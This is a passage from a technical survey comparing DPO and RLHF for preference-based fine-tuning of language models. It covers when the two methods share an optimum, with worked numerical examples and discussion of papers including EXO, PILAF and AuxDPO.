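With only a few labels that disagree, the fitted odds are finite but noisy. If annotators choose C over A four times in five, C has about a 27% chance of winning nine of ten comparisons instead of the expected eight. The fitted odds are then 9 instead of 4. Both methods raise those odds to the power 1/β when they compute the policy, so at β = 0.5 the policy's odds of C against A are 32.4 instead of 6.4. At β = 0.1, the one extra win multiplies the policy's odds by more than 3,000.

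### Preferences that don't follow Bradley-Terry

If annotators' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, no reward matches all of them, and the fitted reward is only an approximation. DPO and two-stage RLHF reach the same approximation, since the correspondence between their losses doesn't depend on where the labels came from. In this case, though, the result depends on which pairs annotators compared.

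Suppose they still choose B over A and C over B two times in three, but choose C over A only 60% of the time instead of the 80% the model requires. With β = 0.5 and unlimited data, both methods give the following result.

| Comparisons | Fitted reward gap, C minus A | π(C)/π(A) |
|---|---|---|
| A with B and B with C only | 1.386 | 6.4 |
| All pairs equally often | 0.735 | 1.7 |
| Almost all A with C | 0.405 | 0.9 |

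Whether the trained model prefers C to A thus depends on a decision about data collection that the theorem allowed us to ignore.

The preference model often fails when annotators with different tastes are pooled. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that DPO and RLHF still return the same policy in this case if β in the DPO loss equals the KL weight in RLHF. It also shows that this policy generally differs from the one that is optimal for people's average utility. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often. The first is better by 1 for 70% of annotators and worse by 3 for the other 30%. It is worse by 0.2 on average, so the policy that maximizes average utility at β = 0.5 gives it 40% of the time. But annotators choose it in 52.6% of the pooled comparisons, because a choice doesn't record how strongly the annotator feels. DPO and RLHF both give it 55% of the time.

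### Pairs that the reference model didn't write

The theorem doesn't require both responses in a pair to come from π_ref, although Rafailov and colleagues assume they do. The reference model appears in the loss only as the denominator of the log-ratio, and the source of the responses affects only the frequencies n, which don't change the minimizer. With full coverage, Bradley-Terry labels and unlimited data, minimizing the loss on responses from any model gives π*.

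When the preference pairs don't cover all responses, the result depends on where the pairs come from. Pairs from another model determine the probability ratios between responses that the policy may rarely write, and leave those between its usual responses undetermined. For example, the Olmo pairs that match a strong model's response with a weak model's need not include the reference model's typical responses. The source also affects how precise the estimates are with finite data and, when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, which approximation the fit produces.

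Changing the reference model, by contrast, changes the optimal policy. With the same three rewards and β = 0.5, a uniform reference model makes the optimal probabilities 0.048, 0.190 and 0.762 instead of 0.102, 0.245 and 0.653. Two-stage RLHF would have the same optimum if it also used the uniform reference.

Rafailov and colleagues did not know which model had produced their dialogue data, so they made a substitute reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Those responses already reflect the annotators' preferences. If the original model had written all the pairs in the example, A, B and C would make up 39%, 33% and 28% of the winners. With a reference model that learned these proportions exactly, DPO would arrive at probabilities of 0.063, 0.213 and 0.724. The preferences are counted twice, in the reference model and in the loss, so the policy moves further from the original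 model than it would if that model were the reference at the same β.

### Must the optimal policy rank the chosen response higher?

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (ICML 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues add a condition to the theorem. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if π* gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one for every pair in the data.

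Their argument uses the log-odds of the two responses, δ_π = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). Write Δr for the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. By the formula for the optimal policy,

δ_π* = δ_π_ref + Δr/β

If the reference model strongly favors the rejected response, the first term can outweigh the second, and π* also favors the rejected response. Yang and colleagues argue that the DPO loss always decreases as δ_π increases, so its optimum lies at infinity. On their account, the two methods have different optima whenever δ_π* is negative. They concede in an appendix that substituting the log-ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula is valid whatever the sign of δ_π*, so their objection concerns the optimum, not the algebra.

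A two-response example tests the claim. Let the reference probabilities be 0.9 and 0.1, let the second response have the higher reward by log 2, and let β = 0.5. The reference log-odds of the second response are −2.197 and Δr/β is 1.386, so their condition fails. RLHF's products are 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 4, and dividing by their sum, 1.3, gives

π* = (0.692, 0.308)

For DPO, annotators choose the second response two times in three. Writing u for the gap in implicit reward, β(δ_π − δ_π_ref), the population loss is

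−(2/3) log σ(u) − (1/3) log σ(−u)

The DPO loss is lowest where σ(u) = 2/3, so u = log 2 and δ_π = −2.197 + 1.386 = −0.811. The odds are 0.444, which again gives probabilities of (0.692, 0.308). DPO and RLHF therefore reach the same policy, which favors the response that most annotators reject.

The proof that the condition is necessary is wrong because it leaves out a third of the labels. Yang and colleagues tilt π* slightly toward the chosen response and show that the loss falls, but they count only the records in which that response won. In the example, raising u by 0.1 lowers the loss on those records by 0.032 and raises it by 0.068 on the records in which the other response won. Weighted by two thirds and one third, these changes raise the total loss by 0.001. They also never use the assumption that the condition fails, so their calculation would equally show that π* isn't DPO's minimizer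 when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of their theorem.

If every pair in a dataset has only one label, DPO has no finite optimum, as they claim. But this is true whichever response the reference model favors, and it is also true of a reward model fitted to the same labels. They compare DPO on one-sided labels with RLHF using the true reward.

They also argue that training can get stuck. In what they call the undesirable region, the policy still prefers the rejected response, but less strongly than the reference model does, so δ_π lies between δ_π_ref and zero. As δ_π rises through this region, the weight on the pair's gradient shrinks, and they expect many policies to stall just short of zero. In the example, π* lies in this region, and the average gradient is zero at δ_π = −0.811 because the policy has reached π*.

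With one-sided labels, training does slow down. When δ_π reaches zero, the weight is σ(β δ_π_ref), which is 0.25 in the example, half its starting value. For whole responses from a language model it can be far smaller, such as about 0.009 at β = 0.1 and reference log-odds of −46.7. But the weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not on which response is more probable. After the policy has moved the same distance, training slows just as much on a pair that the reference model already ranked correctly. Slow progress on some pairs before convergence also doesn't change the minimizer.

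Yang and colleagues are right that DPO rewards improvement over the reference model and doesn't guarantee that the preferred response becomes more probable than the rejected one. RLHF with a KL penalty has the same property, so a poor reference model combined with a large β yields a poor policy under either method.

They found that their condition fails in 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a public preference dataset at β = 0.1. The reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7, while Δr/β averaged only 0.20, so the result is close to a count of pairs in which the reference model assigns the chosen text a lower probability. A longer response usually has a much lower probability than a shorter one, whatever its quality. An average Δr/β of 0.20 also implies an average reward gap of 0.02. If these are Bradley-Terry rewards, that gap would mean annotators barely prefer the chosen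 response, so the count may depend on the unit in which the rewards were measured.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds γ times the average of δ_π over the dataset to the RLHF objective. This leads to a DPO loss with a margin subtracted from the implicit reward gap:

γ · ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) )

In the two-response example, γ = 0.0365 is just enough to bring the policy to an even split. That policy's reward minus KL penalty is 0.091, compared with 0.131 for π*. CPO therefore aims at a different policy from RLHF's, and a developer might prefer CPO's if the reference model is bad.

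CPO did better than DPO in their tests, with a length-corrected win rate of 26.6% against 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2. They also deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO and CPO on the rest. DPO scored 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% with these references, and CPO scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This is good evidence that a margin helps when the reference model is bad. It can't show that DPO departs from RLHF, because the test compared only DPO and CPO, and RLHF would also be held close to the damaged reference.

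## How the two objectives differ before the optimum is reached

The equivalence theorem shows only that the two objectives have the same optimal policy, π*. Training starts at the reference model and usually stops before reaching π*. The two objectives can rank the policies along the way differently, so a change that improves a policy under one objective can make it worse under the other.

### Two policies ranked in opposite orders

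On one prompt, a policy's RLHF value J(π) is below its maximum by β · KL(π‖π*), which is an average over the policy's own responses. The DPO loss is above its minimum by the KL divergence from the annotators' choice probabilities to those that the implicit reward predicts, averaged over the pairs in the dataset.

In the three-response example, with β = 0.5 and all three pairs equally common in the data, we can compare the reference model with a skewed policy that almost never answers A.

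| Policy | A | B | C | RLHF value | Excess DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.485 | 0.102 |
| Skewed | 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.719 | 0.744 | 0.235 |
| π* | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.653 | 0.795 | 0 |

The skewed policy scores much higher than the untrained reference model on the RLHF objective, but it also has a higher DPO loss.

| Pair | Annotators | Reference | Skewed | Excess loss, reference | Excess loss, skewed |
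|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 66.7% | 50% | 95.6% | 0.057 | 0.433 |
| C over A | 80% | 50% | 97.7% | 0.193 | 0.272 |
| C over B | 66.7% | 50% | 66.2% | 0.057 | 0.000 |

The skewed policy gets C against B almost exactly right. Its excess loss comes from the pairs that contain A, because it gives A about a hundred times less often than π* does. Its implicit reward for A is therefore far too low to match annotators' preferences, and two thirds of the comparisons involve A. This error has little effect on KL(π‖π*), because the policy gives A only once in a thousand responses. A policy that never answered A and divided its responses optimally between B and C would have a value only 0.054 below the maximum, but its DPO loss would be infinite, because annotators sometimes choose A.

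The ranking also depends on the dataset. If more than about 80% of the comparisons were between B and C, with the rest split equally, the skewed policy would have the lower DPO loss, though π* would still minimize that loss.

### Errors in rewards and errors in probabilities

The gradients show the same contrast during training. RLHF's policy gradient weights each sampled response by r − r̂, its true reward minus its implicit reward. Subtracting the same quantity for a second, independently sampled response doesn't change the average. Averaging over the two orders then gives

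∇J = ½ E_{y,y′∼π}[ (Δr − Δr̂) · (∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x)) ]

where Δr is the true reward of y minus that of y′, and Δr̂ is the same gap in implicit reward. With Bradley-Terry labels, DPO follows

−∇L = β E_{(y,y′)∼D}[ (σ(Δr) − σ(Δr̂)) · (∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x)) ]

RLHF samples pairs of responses from the current policy and corrects errors in the reward gap between them, while DPO takes its pairs from the dataset and corrects errors in the preference probability. The probability error becomes tiny when the true reward gap and the policy's implicit reward gap are both large. If the true gap is 10 and the implicit gap is 5, RLHF's error is 5 and DPO's is 0.007.

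The two objectives' gradients point in different directions from the first step. Suppose each response in the example has its own adjustable score. Starting from the reference model, RLHF's gradient on the scores of A, B and C is −0.243, 0.062 and 0.180. DPO's is −0.078, 0 and 0.078, so DPO leaves B's score unchanged while RLHF raises it.

This comparison assumes that RLHF optimizes the true reward. In practice, it optimizes a reward model trained in stage one, where the loss weights errors by how often the examples appear in the dataset, as DPO's loss does. RLHF weights errors by the policy's own probabilities only in stage two, when it optimizes the policy.

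### Forward KL and EXO

Ji and colleagues, who derived the identity for J(π), designed efficient exact optimization (EXO) to follow RLHF's gradient without reinforcement learning. EXO samples K responses to a prompt from the reference model and forms two distributions over them. The first assigns each response a probability proportional to π/π_ref, and the second a probability proportional to exp(r/β). The loss is the KL divergence from the first to the second. As K grows without limit, the gradient of this loss approaches that of KL(π‖π*), for any network and at any point in training.

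They then generalize DPO to K responses with numerical rewards. As K goes to infinity, the gradient of the generalized loss becomes that of the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), which averages over responses from π*, whereas the reverse KL that RLHF minimizes averages over the policy's own responses. They conclude that DPO minimizes the forward KL and so reaches the RLHF optimum only if the network can represent it.

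The proof doesn't cover the ordinary loss with two responses and one recorded choice. The summary can also mislead, because KL(π*‖π) is 0.561 for the reference model and 0.376 for the skewed policy, the opposite order from the DPO loss. Another version of the theorem keeps β where DPO puts it and compares the optimal policy for β = 1 with a geometric blend of the trained policy and the reference model. It gives 0.161 for the reference model and 0.351 for the skewed policy, the same order as the DPO loss. The two policies in the example are enough to show, without either version of the theorem, that DPO's loss doesn't follow the RLHF objective away from the optimum.

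EXO isn't exact on recorded choices either. For a preference pair, Ji and colleagues replace the label with a probability of 1 − ε for the chosen response and ε for the rejected one. If annotators choose one response with probability p, the loss for that pair is lowest at an implicit reward gap of

(2p − 1) · log( (1 − ε)/ε )

For C against A with ε = 0.01, the formula gives a gap of 2.757, about twice the true gap of 1.386. Its advantage over DPO's loss is that it gives a finite gap when the labels are unanimous, here 4.595.

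Ji and colleagues found that on sentiment control with GPT-2 large, both versions of EXO reached higher reward than the competing methods at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The generalized DPO loss improved on ordinary DPO with four responses per prompt but got worse with eight. On summarization and dialogue, they trained 2.8-billion-parameter models and asked GPT-4 to compare the outputs with the dataset's chosen responses. The table gives win rates in percent.

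| Method | Trained on | Summarization | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | 30.5 | 37.0 |
| EXO | Preference pairs | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| Generalized DPO | Reward model | 41.0 | 49.0 |
| PPO | Reward model | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| EXO | Reward model | 64.0 | 60.0 |

EXO beats DPO by a wide margin, but the difference in objectives may not explain the whole gap. PPO maximizes the same objective as EXO with a reward model, yet it scores 12 points lower on summarization and 8 lower on dialogue, so the optimization procedure also matters a great deal. Ji and colleagues also gave EXO and DPO the same hyperparameters, although the same β need not have the same effect in both losses. Their estimates of how each method changed the probabilities of sampled responses to a film-review prompt give more direct evidence. EXO's changes were close to those of the optimal policy on responses that the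 starting model gave often, while DPO left too much probability on rare ones, as one would expect from a loss that penalizes the skewed policy for giving A too little probability.

### The squared penalty inside the pairwise loss

DPO's loss contains no explicit KL term, so what holds the policy near the reference model early in training? Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, answer this by expanding the loss around the reference model. Write ρ for the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that the gap in implicit reward is βρ. For small ρ, the DPO loss is approximately

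log 2 − (β/2) · E_D[ρ] + (β²/8) · E_D[ρ²]

The second term rewards the policy for raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The third penalizes any change in the relative probabilities of the two responses. This squared penalty is averaged over the dataset, whereas the KL penalty is averaged over the policy's own responses.

Tang and colleagues show that if the pairs came from the current policy, the gradient of the squared penalty ½E[ρ²] would point in the same direction as the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). Their formula makes the two gradients equal, but the squared penalty's is twice as large because each pair contributes two responses.

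When the pairs come from a fixed dataset, the penalties can differ greatly. For the skewed policy, ½E[ρ²] is 16.0 when the three pairs are equally common and 0.417 when the pairs are sampled from the policy itself. Almost all of the 16.0 comes from A.

A toy example from Tang and colleagues shows that reducing one penalty does not always reduce the other. The reference distribution and the data are each a mixture of three bell curves, and the policy is a copy of the reference shifted by an adjustable amount. Both penalties are zero at a shift of zero, but the squared penalty has other local minima far away, where gradient descent can get stuck.

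They then tracked both penalties while training summarization models with a squared loss instead of the logistic one. When β was large and the policy stayed close to the reference, the two penalties rose together. When β was small, the squared penalty grew quickly and was a poor indicator of the KL divergence. Where the two moved together, the KL ranged from 10^−0.5 to 10^1.5 and the squared penalty from 10^−1.5 to 10^0.5. The KL values were about ten times larger, but both ranges span a factor of 100. The paper nonetheless describes the KL as varying far more.

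The expansion also implies that DPO needs twice the β of the squared loss for the same strength of regularization. In an experiment with an 11-billion-parameter model as the judge, the squared loss did best at a β of about 1 and DPO at about 10. DPO did need the larger β, but the factor was about 10 instead of 2, perhaps because the expansion holds only near the reference model. The best win rates were similar and came at similar KL divergences, so the choice of loss mattered less than how far the policy moved from the reference model.

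### Choosing pairs that bring the objectives together

DPO's gradient becomes close to RLHF's if the training pairs come from the right distribution. For small errors,

σ(Δr) − σ(Δr̂) ≈ σ′(Δr̂) · (Δr − Δr̂)

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the implicit gap grows. To cancel it, one can sample each pair with probability proportional to π(y|x) · π(y′|x) / σ′(Δr̂). Since 1/σ′(u) = 2 + e^u + e^(−u), this distribution is a mixture of two simple procedures. One draws both responses from the current policy. The other draws one response from a distribution proportional to π · exp(r̂), which exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other from one proportional to π · exp(−r̂), which partly undoes it. If the current policy in the example is π* at β = 0.5, these two distributions are the optimal policies for β = 1/3 and β = 1.

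Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, proved that with this sampler DPO's gradient matches the RLHF gradient up to a second-order error. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, state the result for the objective on each prompt. The sampled loss has the same gradient as a positive multiple of −J(π) plus an error term. The error term averages, over pairs from the current policy, the squared error in the reward gap times a coefficient. They bound the coefficient by

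δ / ( 6√3 · σ′(R + δ) )

where R is the range of the true rewards and δ is the largest error in any implicit gap. The error is small when the policy already fits the rewards well. It can be large when the fit is poor or the rewards span a wide range, because σ′(R + δ) falls roughly exponentially.

At the reference model in the example, all implicit rewards are zero, so the sampler draws both responses from the reference model. DPO's gradient on the three scores is −0.055, 0.015 and 0.040. The theorem's multiple is 1/4 here, and a quarter of the RLHF gradient is −0.061, 0.016 and 0.045. The match is much closer than with equally frequent pairs, and B's score now rises, as it does under RLHF. The bound on the coefficient is 2.4 at this point, which is too loose to guarantee anything, although the largest actual coefficient is 0.13. Once every gap is within 0.1 of its correct value, the bound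 falls to 0.064.

Shi, Song and colleagues tested the effect of reward range on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using a harmlessness classifier as the true reward. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew with the scale. This fits the theorem, but larger rewards also move the optimal policy further from the reference model at a given β, so slower training could produce the same pattern.

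The multiple in the theorem varies between prompts. In the example it falls from 0.25 at the reference model to 0.223 at π*, so prompts on which the policy has already moved count for less. Feng and colleagues add a weight for each prompt that cancels this effect. They also tested a simplified sampler on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same reward model to label the pairs, in place of human annotators, and to score the results. The sampler reached higher reward at lower KL divergence than the other sampling schemes, and it cut annotation and computing costs by more than 40% when training alternated between collecting pairs and fitting the policy to them.

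The choice of sampler also affects how fast training converges. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) proved that, with exact gradients, uniform sampling converges linearly, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Their online sampler, a forerunner of the one above, converges quadratically, so each step roughly squares a small error.

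Like other forms of online DPO, these samplers give up the fixed dataset that let DPO train with little compute. To avoid the expansion error, Shi, Song and colleagues suggest fitting implicit gaps with a squared error on pairs from the current policy. Online identity preference optimization, an existing method of this kind, uses half the difference between the two choice probabilities as its target. For C against A, that target is 0.3, while the reward gap is 1.386, so the method leads to a different policy at the same β.

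## When the model cannot represent the optimal policy

The equivalence theorem assumes the policy can be any distribution over responses. But a network with eight billion parameters has to assign probabilities to all 10^51 possible ten-token responses to a prompt, and to every other length and prompt as well, so it cannot represent most distributions. If it cannot represent π*, the policy class is misspecified, and DPO and RLHF can return different policies even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

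### DPO as a projection

Minimizing the DPO loss brings the policy's predicted choice probabilities as close as possible to the annotators', averaged over the compared pairs. If the model class does not contain π*, the predictions for some of those pairs will be wrong. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection, in which DPO finds the implicit reward nearest to the true reward among those the model can express, with distance weighted by how often each pair is compared.

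Their example has one prompt, three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single parameter θ:

π_θ ∝ (e^θ, e^−θ, 1)

The reference model has θ = 0 and gives each response a probability of one third. Up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, so response 3 is always halfway between the other two. Under the true rewards, response 1 is halfway between the other two, so no value of θ can reproduce them.

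Suppose β = 1 and annotators compare only responses 1 and 3. The true reward gap between them is 1, so the loss is lowest at θ = 1. This raises the probability of response 1 from 0.333 to 0.665. Because the same parameter controls response 2, the best of the three, its probability falls to 0.090. The average reward drops from 2 to 1.845. The next table compares this outcome with DPO's results on other data and with the best policy for the RLHF objective in the same one-parameter class.

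| Method and comparisons | θ | Probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Average reward | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| DPO, only 1 with 3 | 1 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 1.845 | 1.579 |
| DPO, only 1 with 2 | −0.5 | 0.186, 0.506, 0.307 | 2.199 | 2.121 |
| DPO, only 2 with 3 | −2 | 0.016, 0.867, 0.117 | 2.750 | 2.092 |
| DPO, all pairs equally | −0.426 | 0.205, 0.481, 0.314 | 2.167 | 2.109 |
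| RLHF, true reward | −0.995 | 0.091, 0.664, 0.245 | 2.418 | 2.154 |

An unrestricted policy would reach 2.309 in the last column, well above even the best policy in this class. DPO's result depends entirely on which pairs annotators compared. If more than about 65% of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs, DPO moves in the wrong direction. Both the wrong direction and the fall in average reward occur for every β.

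RLHF can't lower the average reward in this way if its reward model is accurate. The reference model belongs to the policy class and has a KL penalty of zero, so its total equals its average reward. The policy that stage two returns has a total at least as high, and its average reward equals its total plus its KL penalty.

The comparison is fair to DPO only if stage one could have learned the true reward from the same data. It could not do so from comparisons of responses 1 and 3 alone, because nothing would determine the reward of response 2. But if 98% of the comparisons are between 1 and 3 and each of the other pairs gets 1%, then with unlimited data an unrestricted reward model recovers all three reward gaps exactly, while DPO ends at θ = 0.91 with an average reward of 1.846. The uniform reference model also satisfies the usual coverage condition, since no policy can raise any response's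 probability more than threefold, so meeting that condition doesn't prevent DPO from reaching a worse policy when the policy class is too small.

### Offsets that absorb the misfit

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, based on how RLHF behaves when β is large. The optimal policy then stays close to the reference model, and the RLHF objective is nearly quadratic in the parameters. With θ₀ for the reference model's parameters, the maximum for a single prompt is approximately at

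θ* ≈ θ₀ + (1/β) · F⁻¹ · E_{y∼π_ref}[ r(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) ]

where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π_ref times its own transpose. It measures how quickly the distribution changes as the parameters move. In the example, the average on the right is (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3 and F is 2/3, so θ* ≈ −1/(2β).

The reward enters this formula only through that one average. Many different rewards therefore lead to the same policy, far more than the prompt-only shifts of the unrestricted case. Adding an offset δ(x, y) to the reward changes nothing, to this order of approximation, as long as

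E_{y∼π_ref}[ δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0

AuxDPO adds such an offset to the implicit reward of each response and fits the offsets together with the policy. In the example, the condition says that responses 1 and 2 must have the same offset. The true rewards then split in only one way, up to a shift:

(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1)

The first part is an implicit reward with βθ = −0.5, and the second is an allowed offset. Together they fit every pair exactly, so the frequencies no longer affect the solution, and θ = −0.5/β matches the RLHF formula.

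This derivation assumes that β is large. At β = 10 the formula gives θ = −0.05, and the exact RLHF optimum is −0.053. At β = 1 it gives −0.5, but the exact optimum is −0.995, so AuxDPO moves θ only about half as far as it should. Gopalan and colleagues report a synthetic test that corresponds to β = 1. With 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and 5 of each other pair, DPO ended at θ = 0.40 with an average reward of 1.895, on the scale used above. AuxDPO ended at θ = −0.50 with an average reward of 2.199, so it avoided the reversal but did not reach the RLHF policy. With 10 comparisons of each pair, the average reward was 2.17 for DPO and 2.20 for AuxDPO.

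They then fine-tuned language models, either on preference pairs made from 80% of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test across many subjects, or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The table gives the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in each setting. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP adds a penalty that encourages a high probability for the chosen response.

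| Training data | Untrained | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 25.37 | 46.60 | 47.17 | 48.25 | 51.95 |
| UltraFeedback | 25.37 | 27.06 | 31.73 | 32.64 | 39.26 |

AuxDPO's largest gains came when the test questions differed from the training data. After training on UltraFeedback, DPO scored below the untrained model in several subjects. In history, for example, DPO scored 32.55%, the untrained model 38.06%, and AuxDPO 47.41%.

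It is less clear that the offsets worked for the reason the theory gives. The condition on them is a system of equations with one equation per trainable parameter. An eight-billion-parameter model therefore has eight billion equations, while a batch of a few pairs has only a handful of offsets. Unless the gradients are linearly dependent, the only solution is to set every offset to zero, which gives back ordinary DPO. The implementation replaces the condition with a penalty, adds a small term that rewards larger offsets, and caps each offset at 1. Such an offset can also absorb a noisy label that the policy would otherwise have to fit, which would help a model of any capacity. However, AuxDPO had a marked advantage in runs that trained only the last block of the network or a small low-rank adapter, which favors the misspecification account. AuxDPO also reserved about three times as much GPU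 memory as DPO.

### Which of the two classes is too small

RLHF has two model classes, one for the reward and one for the policy, and either can be inadequate. Developers often use a smaller model for the reward than for the policy. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), for instance, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Shi, Song and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO in all four combinations of adequate and inadequate classes, assuming unlimited comparisons, exact optimization and pairs drawn from the reference model. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

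| | Policy class contains π* | Policy class lacks π* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains the true reward | Both methods return π* | RLHF returns the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| Reward class lacks the true reward | DPO returns π*; RLHF can do worse | Same policy if both classes express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

Their proof for the top right cell uses a class equivalent to the one-parameter model above, but with rewards r, r and 0. Responses 1 and 2 are equally good, but any θ other than zero favors one of them. The comparisons push θ equally in both directions, so DPO stays at the uniform reference model whatever r and β are. RLHF is optimized over the whole distribution, so favoring either good response is worthwhile if it makes the bad one rare enough. The RLHF optimum differs from the uniform policy exactly when r exceeds 3β. With r = 2 and β =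 0.5, it gives one of the good responses about 97% of the time and achieves an objective value of 1.462, compared with 1.333 for the uniform policy.

New samples don't help DPO in this example. At the uniform policy, even the sampler that aligns DPO's gradient with RLHF's draws uniform pairs, so the pairs' contributions to the gradient cancel again. Gopalan and colleagues regard this example as degenerate because it depends on the symmetry of the rewards. In their own example, DPO leaves the policy worse than it started.

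The result reverses if the reward model is restricted instead of the policy. Suppose the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must score response 3 halfway between the other two. The reward model then learns a constant, so stage two only minimizes the KL penalty and returns the reference model. DPO finds π*, which at r = 2 and β = 0.5 gives each good response probability 0.495 and the bad one 0.009.

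If the reward and policy classes are both too small but can express exactly the same rewards, up to shifts that depend only on the prompt, the stage-one loss still corresponds to the DPO loss. Stage two then returns the DPO policy. In the one-parameter example, RLHF with a reward model restricted to the form (φ, −φ, 0) repeats DPO's mistake, giving θ = 1 when annotators compare only responses 1 and 3.

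Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) had proved this result earlier in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, and their version holds for any dataset, however small or badly chosen. They first prove it with a penalty on low entropy instead of a reference model, and with a reward class made up of the log-probabilities that the policies assign to whole responses. Adding a reference model turns these into log-ratios, which may fall outside the class, so their second theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the minimizer of the DPO loss over all policies. Shi, Song and colleagues define the reward class by log-ratios, so they don't need this assumption.

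Online DPO can beat both methods in this special case because it changes the weights of the projection. With rewards 2, 3 and 1 and β = 1, pairs drawn from the reference model lead both RLHF and DPO to θ = −0.426 and a total of 2.109. If both responses in each pair come from the current policy, training settles at about θ = −0.87 with a total of 2.152. The best total in the class is 2.154. Online DPO gets closer to it because its comparisons concentrate on responses the policy produces often, which are the ones that matter for the RLHF objective.

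When one class is strictly larger than the other, Shi, Song and colleagues construct cases where DPO wins and cases where the other method wins. One of these is quite artificial, since its policy class contains every distribution except π*. Which method does better then depends on whether the fitted reward model or DPO's implicit reward is closer to the true reward.

In general, the optimal policy is likely to be harder to represent than the reward. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas the policy's probability for each token must reflect the soft value of what could follow. That value depends on both the reward and the reference model's distribution over continuations, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

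Shi, Song and colleagues tested these cases with the GPT-2 model and harmlessness classifier from their test of reward range, running each setting three times. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its output layer and last block. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weakened, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weakened. Online DPO also did better when both were weakened, which they attributed to the reward model being the weaker of the two. These results agree with the theory, but the design favored them, because in the runs with an adequate reward class, RLHF received the true reward instead of a reward model fitted to comparisons.

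### How much data each method needs

With limited data, a class that contains the right answer can still return the wrong one. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* treats the case where the reward is a linear function of d_R features and the log-probability of a response is linear in d_P features, apart from normalization. It measures how much average reward each method loses relative to the best possible policy, leaving out the KL penalty. After n comparisons, the estimation error has these orders:

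RLHF: √( d_R / n )    DPO: d_P / ( β n )

Both methods also lose some reward because they optimize the penalized objective instead of the reward alone. If the two feature counts are equal and we ignore constants, DPO's error is smaller once n exceeds d/β². For 1,000 features and β = 0.1, that is 100,000 comparisons. The comparison changes if the developer can tune β. A smaller β reduces the loss from the penalty but increases DPO's estimation error, and the best compromise is a β of order √(d_P/n). DPO's error is then of order √(d_P/n), the same rate as RLHF's, and the method with fewer features has the advantage.

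The same analysis covers a true reward that isn't linear. If the best linear fit is off by at most ε on every response, the bound for RLHF gains a term of 2ε that more data can't remove. The matching term for DPO is at most 2ε and also shrinks in proportion to β, so lowering β as the dataset grows can drive it toward zero. This result is the finite-data counterpart of the case where only the reward class is too small, and it relies on policy features rich enough to express every linear reward.

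Shi, Song and colleagues found that learning a reward model can take fewer comparisons than learning the policy directly, even when both have the same number of features and each can represent its target. Their task has responses of two tokens, each described by d features. Only k of the first token's d reward weights are nonzero, as when a few factors out of many decide what people like. An estimator that looks for sparse solutions can therefore learn the reward from fewer comparisons. The policy's weights for the first token must also include the value of what can come second, which depends on the reference model and on every feature, so they are not sparse.

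They fix the second token's weights at their correct values and measure the average squared error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs. For a reward model restricted to k nonzero weights, the error is of order k log d / n. For DPO it is of order d/n, and no estimator of the policy can beat that order once n is at least about d². They cite evidence that 4.2% to 7.5% of the weights are enough to fine-tune a reward model on top of a pretrained network. With d = 1,000 and k = 50, k log d is about 345, so the reward model needs roughly a third as many comparisons as DPO for the same error, ignoring constant factors.

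The separation is proven only for the estimator that finds the best k weights, which is computationally hard in general. The practical alternative penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and has a proven error bound of order √(k log d / n). That bound is below d/n only when n is less than d²/(k log d), but the proof of DPO's lower bound requires n to be at least about d². An advantage for the practical estimator therefore remains a conjecture. These rates are consistent with the earlier ones, since a squared reward error of order d/n and a loss in average reward of order √(d/n) describe the same precision.

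Their experiment used much smaller samples. They trained GPT-2 large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once as a reward model with a linear output layer and once with DPO, and compared how well the two learned rewards predicted preferences. The reward model did better than DPO as the sample size fell, for both overall quality and safety labels. Neither model used a sparse estimator, so the result supports the theorem less than it supports the broader idea that the reward is easier to learn.

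### The same network, different results

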